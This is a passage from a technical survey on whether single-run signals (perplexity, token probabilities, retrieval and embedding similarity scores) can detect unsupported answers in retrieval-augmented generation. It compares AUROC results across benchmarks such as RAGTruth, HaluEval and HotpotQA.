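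They then ran each finished answer through the model to get its token probabilities. The prompt contained the question and the passages, but not the instruction to alter the answer. Suppose a supported answer has 25 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, which gives a perplexity of 1.05. If the altered version contains a wrong year with a token probability of 0.01, and nothing else changes, the perplexity rises to 1.26, a visible increase even though perplexity averages over the whole answer.

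Length can distort such a comparison, because a longer answer has more room for an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked everything that the source contradicts or does not support. Among Llama-2-13B's answers, the share with at least one marked error rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75 for that model, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty measures tested.

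To remove this shortcut, Ansari and Agrahari matched supported and unsupported answers of similar word count. The table gives AUROCs for the matched answers. The combined score in the last column adds three other measures to perplexity.

| Questions | Model | Answers | Length alone | Perplexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Phi-3-mini | 2,208 | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.842 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma-3-4B | 1,414 | 0.509 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
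| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 774 | 0.517 | 0.883 | 0.846 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 786 | 0.502 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| SQuAD | Phi-3-mini | 1,882 | 0.504 | 0.881 | 0.859 |
| SQuAD | Gemma-3-4B | 1,238 | 0.519 | 0.871 | 0.868 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | 746 | 0.530 | 0.885 | 0.869 |
| SQuAD | Qwen2.5-14B | 836 | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

Perplexity separated supported from unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. Answer length cannot explain this result, because length alone performed close to chance. Other ways of summarising the token probabilities did about as well as perplexity, while semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight rows. For short answers with an inserted error, one run was usually enough.

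### Answers written from a single passage

The next test used errors the models made without being told to. Each model answered from only the top-ranked passage, and a language model judged whether the passage supported the answer. Ansari and Agrahari ran this test on five combinations of model and dataset and highlight two in which the ranking reversed. In a related test, they gave the models two to four passages. Each AUROC below comes from 100 answers, with the number of unsupported answers in brackets.

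| Passages | Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 (71) | 0.200 (93) | – |
| 2 | 0.754 (30) | 0.757 (43) | 0.634 (42) |
| 3 | 0.790 (32) | 0.759 (43) | 0.663 (34) |
| 4 | 0.825 (26) | 0.827 (48) | 0.620 (33) |

An AUROC of 0.200 means that the supported answer gets the higher risk score in 80% of pairs of supported and unsupported answers. Reversing the score would not fix this, because the reversed score would fail on the same model with two passages.

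Qwen's AUROC of 0.200 is also imprecise, because only seven of its 100 answers were supported and each of those seven determines a seventh of the value. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.069 to 0.398, and Gemma's runs from 0.180 to 0.400. Both intervals lie below 0.5, so chance is unlikely to explain either reversal taken on its own, but highlighting two of five combinations makes extreme values more likely.

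With two passages, the AUROC for Gemma and Qwen rose to about 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B did worse, and a third and fourth passage brought no clear improvement. Llama's confidence intervals start at 0.50 to 0.55, so its perplexity may have been little better than guessing.

Across five random samples of one-passage answers, perplexity tended to have a lower AUROC where more of the answers were unsupported (rank correlation −0.805). This is consistent with missing evidence causing perplexity to fail, but the correlation does not rule out other causes. Adding passages does not always help. Qwen gave slightly more unsupported answers with four passages than with two, and *URAG* found that retrieving more documents can amplify confident errors on multiple-choice questions.

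### Low perplexity from the source or from memory

Suppose a user asks when Old Trafford opened, and the only retrieved passage describes the stadium without giving a date. A model that learned the date in training might answer "1910" with a probability of 0.95, and it might give the same answer with the same probability if the passage did include the date. The perplexity is 1.05 in both cases, but the passage supports the answer only in the second.

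Perplexity alone can't distinguish an answer based on the passage from one based on the model's memory, because both sources contribute to the same token probabilities.

This would explain an AUROC near 0.5. For the AUROC to fall well below 0.5, supported answers must be harder to predict than unsupported ones. That could happen if the model assigns a lower probability to an unfamiliar name it copies from the passage than to a famous name it recalls from memory.

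If this account is right, perplexity should be more useful when the prompt contains a relevant passage. *RAGognizer* (2026) tested this on answers to PopQA questions. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.83 when the passage contradicted what a model would have learned in training, 0.81 when the two agreed, and 0.62 with no passage. However, these perplexities came from Qwen3-4B, which stood in for the model that wrote the answers. The result therefore shows how well a model can detect errors in another model's answers, which is easier than detecting its own.

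### Refusals labelled as unsupported

Ansari and Agrahari read the failures and found two recurring patterns. In one, the model answered from memory. In the other, it declined to answer but repeated names from the question. For example, it might write that the passage does not say where a certain composer was born. If the passage never mentions the composer, the judge could label this answer unsupported.

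Refusals use standard phrases and repeat words already in the prompt, so they tend to have low perplexity. Counting them as unsupported can push the AUROC below 0.5 even if perplexity works reasonably well on the other answers. If 40 of Gemma's 71 unsupported answers were refusals with lower perplexity than every supported answer, and the AUROC on the remaining 31 were 0.65, the overall AUROC would be 0.65 × 31/71, or about 0.28, almost exactly the reported result.

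Refusals could also account for some of the recovery. The models probably had less reason to refuse when given a second passage, and fewer refusals would raise the AUROC without changing how perplexity ranks factual claims. Ansari and Agrahari give no count of refusals, so the reversal is weaker evidence about answers from memory than it appears from the figures of 0.285 and 0.200. Two judges agreed on 99.8% of the one-passage labels, but they may have treated refusals the same way.

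### Inserted errors and natural errors

The three combinations in the retrieval test also appear in the table of altered answers, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91. On natural answers, perplexity from the same models had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.83, even with two to four passages. Some of the gap may come from length, which the retrieval test did not control for, but there is also a more basic reason to expect a gap.

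The model generates a natural error from the question and passages in its prompt, so it usually gave that text a fairly high probability. An inserted error can be text that the model would almost never generate from that prompt. In the 25-token example, an inserted year with a probability of 0.01 raised the perplexity from 1.05 to 1.26. If the model had generated the same wrong year itself, with a probability of 0.6, the perplexity would be only 1.07, even though the two answers could read equally well.

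Tests with inserted errors therefore measure something close to whether the model would have written the text. In ordinary use, the model did write the text, so the answer is always yes. This difference helps reconcile the high AUROCs for altered answers with the results of Soudani and colleagues, whose models had chosen their answers themselves and often showed no rise in uncertainty when they kept one that the passage contradicted.

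Inserted errors are still a reasonable test for some uses, such as using a model to check whether someone has changed a figure in a summary. The AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 is relevant to that task, but it overstates how well perplexity would reveal a model's own mistakes.

### What the combined score adds

The combined score is a logistic regression on perplexity, the mean token probability, the minimum token probability and semantic drift. Ansari and Agrahari define semantic drift as the distance between the embeddings of the answer $a$ and the retrieved text $E$:

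$$\mathrm{Drift}(a,E)=\lVert e(a)-e(E)\rVert_2$$

For vectors of length one, drift equals √(2 − 2cos), so it contains the same information as answer-passage similarity. A cosine of 0.8 gives a drift of about 0.63.

On the altered answers, the combined score ranked answers no better than perplexity did overall, with a mean AUROC of 0.862 against 0.867. But it was better calibrated, with a mean calibration error of 0.035, compared with 0.072 for perplexity after Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a raw score into a probability.

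For every model and dataset, there was a threshold above which at least 95% of answers were unsupported. Flagging the answers above it caught a median of 37% of the unsupported answers for perplexity and 30% for the combined score. The 95% figure depends on how common unsupported answers are. If the test sets held equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, the perplexity threshold wrongly flagged about 2% of the supported ones. In a system where one answer in ten is unsupported, only about 68% of the flagged answers would then be unsupported.

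Ansari and Agrahari also tested the measures on 875 question-answering examples from RAGTruth, a dataset with naturally occurring errors and human labels. The table gives the AUROCs, with a column for each model used to compute the token probabilities.

| Measure | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.606 | 0.515 | 0.599 | 0.615 | 0.584 |
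| Mean token probability | 0.631 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.646 | 0.632 |
| Semantic drift | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Combined score | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.629 | 0.644 | 0.643 |

Perplexity's mean AUROC was 0.584, far below its results on altered answers. The combined score reached 0.643, but semantic drift contributed little to it. Drift alone performed close to chance, while mean token probability alone reached 0.632, only 0.011 below the combined score. For Qwen2.5-14B, mean token probability did slightly better than the combined score.

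The difference between the mean probability and perplexity may come from rare, very improbable tokens. In the 25-token example, changing one probability from 0.95 to 0.0001 lowers the arithmetic mean only from 0.95 to 0.91, but raises the perplexity from 1.05 to 1.52. Such a token may come from a factual error, or just from a phrase that the scoring model would not have used.

That matters because other models wrote the RAGTruth answers, so the scores measure how improbable the finished text is under a second model and are not single-run signals. A fairer test would have each model score its own answers.

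### Models scoring their own answers

Two groups ran that test on RAGTruth. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) used perplexity as a baseline for their detector, which compares a model's use of its source with its use of memory. Agnimo and colleagues recomputed the token probabilities of about 1,960 answers from each of three models. Both groups tested summaries and descriptions of structured data as well as answers to questions.

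| Model | Perplexity, Yeh and colleagues | Perplexity, Agnimo and colleagues | Sequence probability, Agnimo and colleagues | Token count, Agnimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | – | – | – |

Perplexity helped separate supported from unsupported answers for Llama-3-8B and, to a lesser extent, Mistral-7B, but it performed at or below chance for both Llama-2 models. A different group later added the Llama-3-8B answers to RAGTruth and annotated them, so the model may not be the only reason for its higher score of 0.71.

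The low values for Llama-2-13B also complicate the explanation based on missing evidence. Many of the RAGTruth tasks, such as summarising a news article, supply everything the model needs. Yeh and colleagues found an even lower AUROC, 0.25, for the same model on HalluRAG, whose questions GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia sentences. They used only questions that the supplied article could answer. Perplexity can therefore be unreliable even when the source contains the answer.

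Length may explain part of the reversal on RAGTruth. Longer answers contained more errors, and if their average token was also easier to predict, perplexity would rank them as safer. Sequence probability, which falls as an answer gets longer, had a higher AUROC than perplexity for all three models that Agnimo and colleagues tested. When they compared answers of similar length, sequence probability remained useful for Mistral-7B, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75, but fell to around chance or below for both Llama-2 models, which suggests that most of its apparent value for those two models came from length.

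RAGTruth also records whether an answer contradicts the source or adds something the source does not mention. Agnimo and colleagues found that the uncertainty measures ranked in nearly the same order for both kinds of error, although the best one could differ. So the poor results for perplexity do not seem to come from mixing the two kinds of error.

Some of the human labels are wrong. Yeh and colleagues reviewed 40 RAGTruth answers that their detector appeared to misjudge and attributed most of the failures to wrong labels or poor source documents. These problems are probably much less common across the whole dataset, because the review covered only apparent mistakes. Still, some of perplexity's apparent failures may also be labelling errors.

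### Whether length-normalised entropy needs several answers

In the same experiments, Yeh and colleagues report much better results for the baseline length-normalised entropy. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.70 for Llama-2-7B, 0.77 for Llama-2-13B, 0.71 for Llama-3-8B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. It outperforms perplexity for three of the four models, but it is a single-run signal only if it can be calculated from the answer being checked, without sampling others.

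Researchers use the name for both. The single-answer version averages the token entropy $H_n$ over the $N$ positions of the answer, while the sampled version averages the negative log probabilities of $B$ answers after dividing each by its length $N_b$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n\qquad\text{or}\qquad-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{N_b}\ln P(r_b\mid x)$$

*INSIDE* (2024) and *HIDE and Seek* (2025) describe the sampled version and attribute it to Malinin and Gales. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) attributes the single-answer version to the same researchers, and Villani and colleagues also classify the score as needing one pass. The software behind *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses samples if it has them. Otherwise it uses the average negative log probability of the one answer, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity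 does.

Yeh and colleagues give no formula for the score. They list it under token-level uncertainty, and they specify 20 samples for two other baselines but none for this one. This suggests but doesn't prove that they computed it from a single answer.

Both versions performed much worse when Agnimo and colleagues tested them on RAGTruth. The single-answer version had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 for the two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. The sampled version averaged 0.37 with ten answers. *TPA* (2025) lists 0.59 for Llama-2-7B and 0.70 for Llama-3-8B. It also lists the same values for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B on several baselines, so at least one of those columns is doubtful.

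Different selections of answers could explain some of this disagreement. The score used by Yeh and colleagues may also still depend on length, as it would if their code summed the entropies without dividing by the number of tokens. Ranking the three older models by this score gives the same order as ranking them by token count, with Llama-2-7B lowest and Llama-2-13B highest.

The results on HalluRAG look even stronger, with AUROCs of 0.91 for Llama-2-7B, 0.78 for Llama-2-13B and 0.92 for Mistral-7B, but they are based on very few unsupported answers. The published precision and recall figures imply 79 answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 respectively were unsupported. For Mistral-7B, each unsupported answer accounts for a tenth of the AUROC.

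For the two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, only Agnimo and colleagues report RAGTruth results that clearly use the single-answer formula. Their scores of 0.51 to 0.53 are barely better than guessing.

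## What do retrieval scores say about the answer?

Retrieval scores could add information that a model's token probabilities lack. However, the search step computes every score except answer-passage similarity before the model writes its answer, so those scores can't depend on the answer's content.

Suppose a user asks where Manchester United play, and the search step returns a passage about Old Trafford. The model runs twice on the same prompt and gives two different answers.

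| Answer | Query-passage similarity | Reranker score | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | 0.82 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Wembley Stadium | 0.82 | 7.1 | No |

A detector that uses only these scores must assign both answers the same risk, however it combines the scores. On a test set made up only of such pairs, the supported and unsupported answers would have identical sets of scores, so the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

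The same scores can still help predict which questions the model will answer badly. Suppose the top passage has a similarity of 0.9 for half of all questions, and the model answers 10% of these badly. For the other half, the similarity is 0.5, and the model answers 40% badly. Then 80% of the bad answers have the low score and 60% of the good answers have the high one. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.70. A developer could use this score to decide which questions need a human check, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

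### Predicting which questions will get bad answers

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) found weak relationships of this kind in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran Llama-3-8B on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions with two retrieved passages in the prompt, and graded each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. The table gives the rank correlation between each signal and the grade under each of three search methods.

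| Signal | BM25 | BM25, then reranker | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the top passage | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| How tightly the question and passages cluster as embeddings | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Low perplexity of the answer | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Answers tended to be better when the top passage had a high score, under all three search methods. A correlation of 0.22 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63 if half the answers were right. The spread of scores was a less reliable signal, and after reranking, a wider spread was associated with worse answers. With dense retrieval, the passage-based signals became less accurate as the number of passages rose from two to ten, while answer perplexity became more accurate.

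A related task is to predict how much retrieval will improve an answer. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) tested this with Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets. Predictors based on the retrieval scores typically had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual improvement. A model trained to make the prediction from the question and the passages had correlations of up to 0.50. When its input also included the answers written with and without the passages, its correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.89.

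The text of the passages therefore contained useful information that their scores lacked, and the text of the answers added more. The scores are weak partly because of the task itself, since even a perfect passage helps little if the model already knows the answer.

Both experiments measured correctness by comparing answers with reference answers. Whether the retrieved passages support an answer may depend even less on search quality than correctness does. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions. The average relevance of the retrieved passages ranged from 0.671 to 0.852, but the average share of claims that the passages supported stayed between 0.893 and 0.902.

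GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged those answers, which may have made the judgements too lenient. It was also instructed to reply that the evidence was insufficient when the passages didn't answer the question, so poor passages may have led to refusals instead of unsupported claims. The comparison uses averages for each search method, which could hide a relationship between relevance and support on individual questions.

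Query-passage scores are better suited to decisions about the passages. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes corrective RAG, in which an evaluator scores each passage from −1 to 1 before the model answers, and the system uses those scores to choose its sources without needing to know the answer. With the settings for PopQA, the system keeps and condenses the retrieved passages if at least one scores above 0.59. If all of them score below −0.99, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the retrieved passages and web results.

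### When similar evidence is the wrong evidence

Similarity can even fail to show whether the retrieved text suits the case. In *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, wrote reports on 100 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the search step found the three most similar X-rays from other patients and put their reports in the prompt.

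Retrieval raised the reports' clinical accuracy score from 0.201 to 0.402. But 76% of the generated reports included a finding that appeared in a retrieved report and not in the radiologist's report on the actual patient. To estimate how often this would happen by coincidence, Idoko and colleagues compared reports written without retrieval to the evidence retrieval would have supplied, and found a rate of 18%.

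The similarity of the closest match did not predict whether retrieval would introduce a false finding. It averaged 0.9439 when retrieval introduced one and 0.9413 when it didn't. The rates of false findings were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%, from the least similar quarter of cases to the most similar. Each quarter contains only 25 cases, so the dip to 60% could be chance, and this comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

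All the similarity scores fell between 0.860 and 0.979. Idoko and colleagues suggest that anatomy and the way the image was taken affect the score more than disease does. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no labelled disease, retrieval returned at least one report describing an abnormality.

Comparing the generated text with the retrieved reports would not have exposed the false findings either, because the model had taken them from those reports and they matched closely. With retrieval, 95% of the generated reports contained a run of at least eight words copied from a retrieved report and absent from the patient's own.

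### Why one wrong fact barely changes an embedding

Answer-passage similarity depends on the answer, so it can differ between "Old Trafford" and "Wembley Stadium". A common version, given in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024), compares individual sentences. For each of the $k$ sentences $a_i$ in the answer, it finds the most similar sentence $c_j$ in the source, then averages the results:

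$$G=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\,\mathrm{sim}(a_i,c_j)$$

A sentence about an unrelated subject lowers this score, but a wrong date or name may hardly affect it. An embedding model compresses a whole text into one vector and is trained to place texts with related content close together. Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that this training groups texts by shared vocabulary and topic, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities and plausible answers to a question about the capital, so their embeddings can be close.

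*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) measured the effect on 8,327 texts of about 116 words each. For each text, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact changed and a rewrite that kept all the facts. In one near-copy, "magnesium" became "beryllium". An embedding model with 80 million parameters then compared both versions with the original.

The copies with a changed fact had an average similarity of 0.9919 to the original, and the faithful rewrites had 0.8269. The altered copy was closer to the original than the rewrite was in 99.58% of cases. Rewording the text reduced similarity from a perfect score of 1 by about twenty times as much as changing a fact did. A detector based on this similarity would therefore tend to flag a faithful paraphrase before a near-copy with the wrong date.

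The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the difference. But even among the quarter of rewrites that expanded the text least, the altered copies were closer by an average of 0.12. Adeola then trained the model to rank the faithful version first, raising its success rate from 0.42% to 29.37%.

Negation can be just as hard to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about grant funding, one of which adds "very well" to "may be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one sentence was negative instead. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" had similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 under three embedding models.

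### The Semantic Illusion experiments

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether scores of this kind could detect unsupported answers at a fixed catch rate. He used three scores, each higher for riskier answers. The first is one minus the cosine similarity between the answer $r$ and the closest retrieved document $d$ in the set $D$:

$$S_1=1-\max_{d\in D}\cos\big(e(r),e(d)\big)$$

The second uses an entailment classifier. It finds the document that best supports each sentence $r_j$ of the answer, then scores the answer by its least supported sentence:

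$$S_2=1-\min_j\max_{d\in D}P(d\text{ entails }r_j)$$

The third is the share of the answer's content words that have no match in the source with a similarity of 0.3 or more. Only the first counts as a retrieval signal for a single-run check, because the entailment classifier is a separate model run on the text. The main detector averages all three.

To choose a threshold, Sinha scored a set of answers known to be bad and found the value that about 95% of them exceeded. With 600 bad answers, this is roughly the 30th lowest score. The detector flags any new answer that scores at or above the threshold. If future bad answers resemble those in the set, it should catch about 95% of them, but the method gives no guarantee about how many good answers it will flag.

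| Test answers | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio (biographies by GPT-3) | 96.5% | 50% |

For the first test, Sinha made bad answers by taking the answer to a different question on a similar topic. Their average risk score was 0.493, compared with 0.110 for good answers, and the two groups' scores didn't overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 for bad answers and 0.302 for good ones.

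An uninformative score whose threshold caught 95% of bad answers would also flag about 95% of good ones. The false-alarm rate is therefore slightly worse than chance on HaluEval and slightly better on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth rate comes from only 65 good answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%. WikiBio has even fewer good answers, because 92% of its 238 texts contained errors.

If a detector must catch almost every bad answer, a few bad answers with very low risk scores can force its threshold down. On HaluEval the threshold fell to 0.060, far below the average score for either good or bad answers. With a looser requirement, the detector caught 81% of bad answers but still flagged 90% of good ones. Sinha reports no AUROC, so these results don't show how well the scores rank answers overall.

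GPT-4o-mini did much better at the same task when Sinha gave it the document and the answer and asked whether the answer was faithful. It flagged 7% of the good HaluEval answers, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%, and caught 67% of the bad ones. He estimates that the embedding-based detector, at a similar catch rate, flagged about 78% of good answers. The comparison shows that the documents and answers contained evidence that the similarity scores did not capture.

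A larger embedding model from OpenAI also flagged every good answer, and a reranker that processed the document and answer together flagged 99%. Sinha also tested simplified versions of two published detectors, so the results aren't a fair measure of the original methods. His version of HALT-RAG, which combines two entailment classifiers, caught 93% of bad answers and flagged 57% of good ones. That is too many false alarms for most uses but far better than chance, so it doesn't fit his conclusion that all such methods fail. His version of ReDeEP, which examines a model's internal workings, flagged every good answer.

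### How HaluEval's wrong answers came about

ChatGPT wrote the HaluEval errors on instruction, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question from HotpotQA, the relevant text and the right answer, and asked for a plausible wrong answer. One of their examples changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers for each question and then selected the more plausible one.

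The selection step favoured errors that resemble right answers, which makes it hard for a similarity score to tell the two apart. The instructions also allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tended to be longer, a difference unrelated to whether they are factually correct.

The right answers may have looked so risky because being short lowered their similarity scores. A one-word answer such as "Conservative" shares little text with a paragraph about a politician, whereas a full sentence that repeats his name and office shares much more, even if it gives the wrong party.

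Marín reports an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity on the same benchmark. This doesn't directly conflict with Sinha's result, because Marín compared the answer with the question, while Sinha compared it with the source. Marín attributes his high score to how the benchmark was made. With two of his embedding models, right and wrong answers to the same question had an average similarity of only about 0.1, which is surprisingly low for pairs like the two highway numbers.

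Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, to avoid using text that a language model had been instructed to write. He paired each wrong answer with a verified one of similar length. The verified answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. Guessing would give 50%. One person wrote all the wrong answers, so the result may partly reflect that person's style.

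The similarity score's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error. It chose correctly in 88% of pairs when the wrong answer tended to use vocabulary from a neighbouring subject, such as protein folding in an answer about gene editing. It chose correctly in only 57% of pairs in technical fields where the wrong answer kept the usual form and terms. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.365 because the popular misconceptions were closer to the questions than the true answers were.

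### Linking answer sentences to passages

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested whether the pattern of similarities contains more information than a single score, using 5,767 answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

His method builds a graph for each answer, with a node for the question, each passage and each answer sentence of more than ten tokens. It links a passage to the question, another passage or an answer sentence if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4. The consistency score rises with the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage, the number of links per sentence, and the share of sentences that the graph connects to the question.

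A classifier using the graph's features had an AUROC of 0.556 on 875 test answers from six models. The share of linked sentences alone did slightly better, at 0.589. Both results are weak, like the one for semantic drift on RAGTruth.

Shen's main finding is that supported answers had higher average consistency scores than unsupported ones for some models, but lower scores for others. The table gives the supported average minus the unsupported average, so a positive number is the expected result. The last column uses a stricter similarity threshold for drawing links.

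| Model | Answers with errors | Gap, threshold 0.4 | Gap, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.016 | +0.035 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.029 | +0.115 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | +0.007 | +0.052 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.010 | +0.113 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 | +0.085 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 | +0.060 |

Shen proposes that the Llama-2 models' errors stray from the passages, while GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors stay close to the passages' wording. In one case, GPT-4 added an unsupported step to instructions for cleaning a laptop keyboard, and the answer still received the highest possible consistency score.

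That example shows how the graph can miss an error, but there is little evidence of a general reversal. At thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, all six gaps were positive. Shen prefers 0.4 because the split between models is clearest there, which assumes that the split is real. At their overall error rates, GPT-4 would have only about six faulty answers in the test set and GPT-3.5 about eleven. Sinha's false-alarm rates on RAGTruth hardly differed between model families, at 89% for OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama-2 and 88% for Mistral.

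Shen also reversed the scores for Mistral and the two GPT models, which raised the AUROC for all six models together from 0.556 to 0.669. But the AUROC was only 0.524 among the Llama-2 models and 0.509 among the other three, and the reversal lowers the latter to 0.491. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from comparing answers across the two groups. The Llama-2 models made far more errors than the GPT models, so a score that merely helped identify which model wrote an answer would appear to detect errors. Such a score would not help a developer who runs only one model.

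## Does combining confidence with retrieval signals solve the problem?

Combining confidence with retrieval signals has not solved the problem so far. The one published design tested here that uses only single-run signals barely beats guessing, and the better designs rely on extra information, such as the output of a second model that reads the passages.

Combining the two is still reasonable, because equally confident answers can carry different risks depending on the retrieved passages. Suppose the passages contain the answer to half of all questions, and 5% of confident answers to those questions are unsupported, compared with 70% for the other half, where the model answers from memory. If confident answers are equally common in both halves, a detector using confidence alone would assign them all the same risk, about 38%. If it also had an accurate signal of whether the passages contained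 the answer, it could accept the confident answers in the first half and flag those in the second.

Retrieval scores only weakly indicate this, as their low correlations with answer quality showed. The formula also matters, because in a weighted sum, extra confidence lowers the estimated risk by the same amount whether the passages are good or bad. In this example, confidence should count for much more when the passages are good, which requires multiplying the signals or using separate rules for good and bad passages.

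### Adding three signals together

AB-RAG, Kamthan's system for fetching more passages when confidence is low, uses a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{Conf}=0.7\,S_1+0.05\,S_2+0.25\,S_3$$

$S_1$ is the model's certainty, $S_2$ is the similarity between answer and passage, and $S_3$ is the spread of the reranker scores. If the result is below 0.6, the system adds five passages and answers again, for up to three rounds. The table gives the AUROC of each signal and of the sum for predicting whether an answer exactly matches the reference.

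| Model and questions | Certainty | Similarity | Spread | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 | 0.733 |

Certainty alone had a higher AUROC than the sum in all four rows. The comparison may not be exact, because the sum's figures may include answers from later rounds. Kamthan tested each signal alone but did not test the sum with one signal removed, so the effect of dropping a single signal is unknown.

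Only the Qwen row is based entirely on single-run signals, because certainty for the other two models is agreement among three samples.

Kamthan attributes the poor results for similarity to the difference in length between a two-word answer and a long passage. Comparing the answer with only the best-matching passage did not help much (0.398). He first subtracted the spread as a penalty, but switched to adding it as a reward after the penalty scored 0.427 for Claude Haiku on HotpotQA. For Qwen, the reward has the wrong sign. He set the weights by hand after seeing results like these, so the AUROCs do not measure performance on fresh questions.

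The weights give the retrieval signals little influence. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the spread adds at most 0.06 to the sum, and similarity adds at most 0.05. With three samples, certainty contributes 0.23, 0.47 or 0.70, so the other two signals can never change the order of two answers with different levels of agreement. At the threshold of 0.6, an answer passes only if all three samples agree.

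Kamthan reports first-round confidences of 0.83, 0.41 and 0.22 on TriviaQA, where he tested only Claude Haiku. This formula cannot produce any of these values from three samples, so at least some of the published results probably come from a different version.

In his most striking result, 57.6% of Claude Haiku's 139 high-confidence answers on TriviaQA matched the reference exactly, compared with none of its 61 low-confidence answers. Wording may explain part of the gap, because a long answer such as "Wichita, Kansas" fails an exact match with "Wichita", and long answers are also more likely to vary between samples.

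### Multiplying trust by disagreement

Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, propose a product instead. They study a simplified mathematical model of RAG, in which a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and a memory of labelled examples takes the place of documents. Trust in the evidence depends on how close the $k$ nearest examples $U_{(j)}$ are to the question $x$:

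$$w(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\big(-\lVert x-U_{(j)}(x)\rVert^2\big)$$

The discordance score multiplies this trust by the probability that the model withholds from $y_r$, the most common label among those examples:

$$H(x)=w(x)\,\big(1-p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

Suppose three examples are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from a question about Manchester United's stadium, and all three are labelled "Old Trafford". The trust is 0.91. If the model gives "Old Trafford" a probability of only 0.1, the discordance is 0.82. If all three examples were at a distance of 1.5, the same disagreement would give a discordance of only 0.09. Disagreement therefore produces a high discordance only when the evidence is relevant, which a weighted sum cannot ensure.

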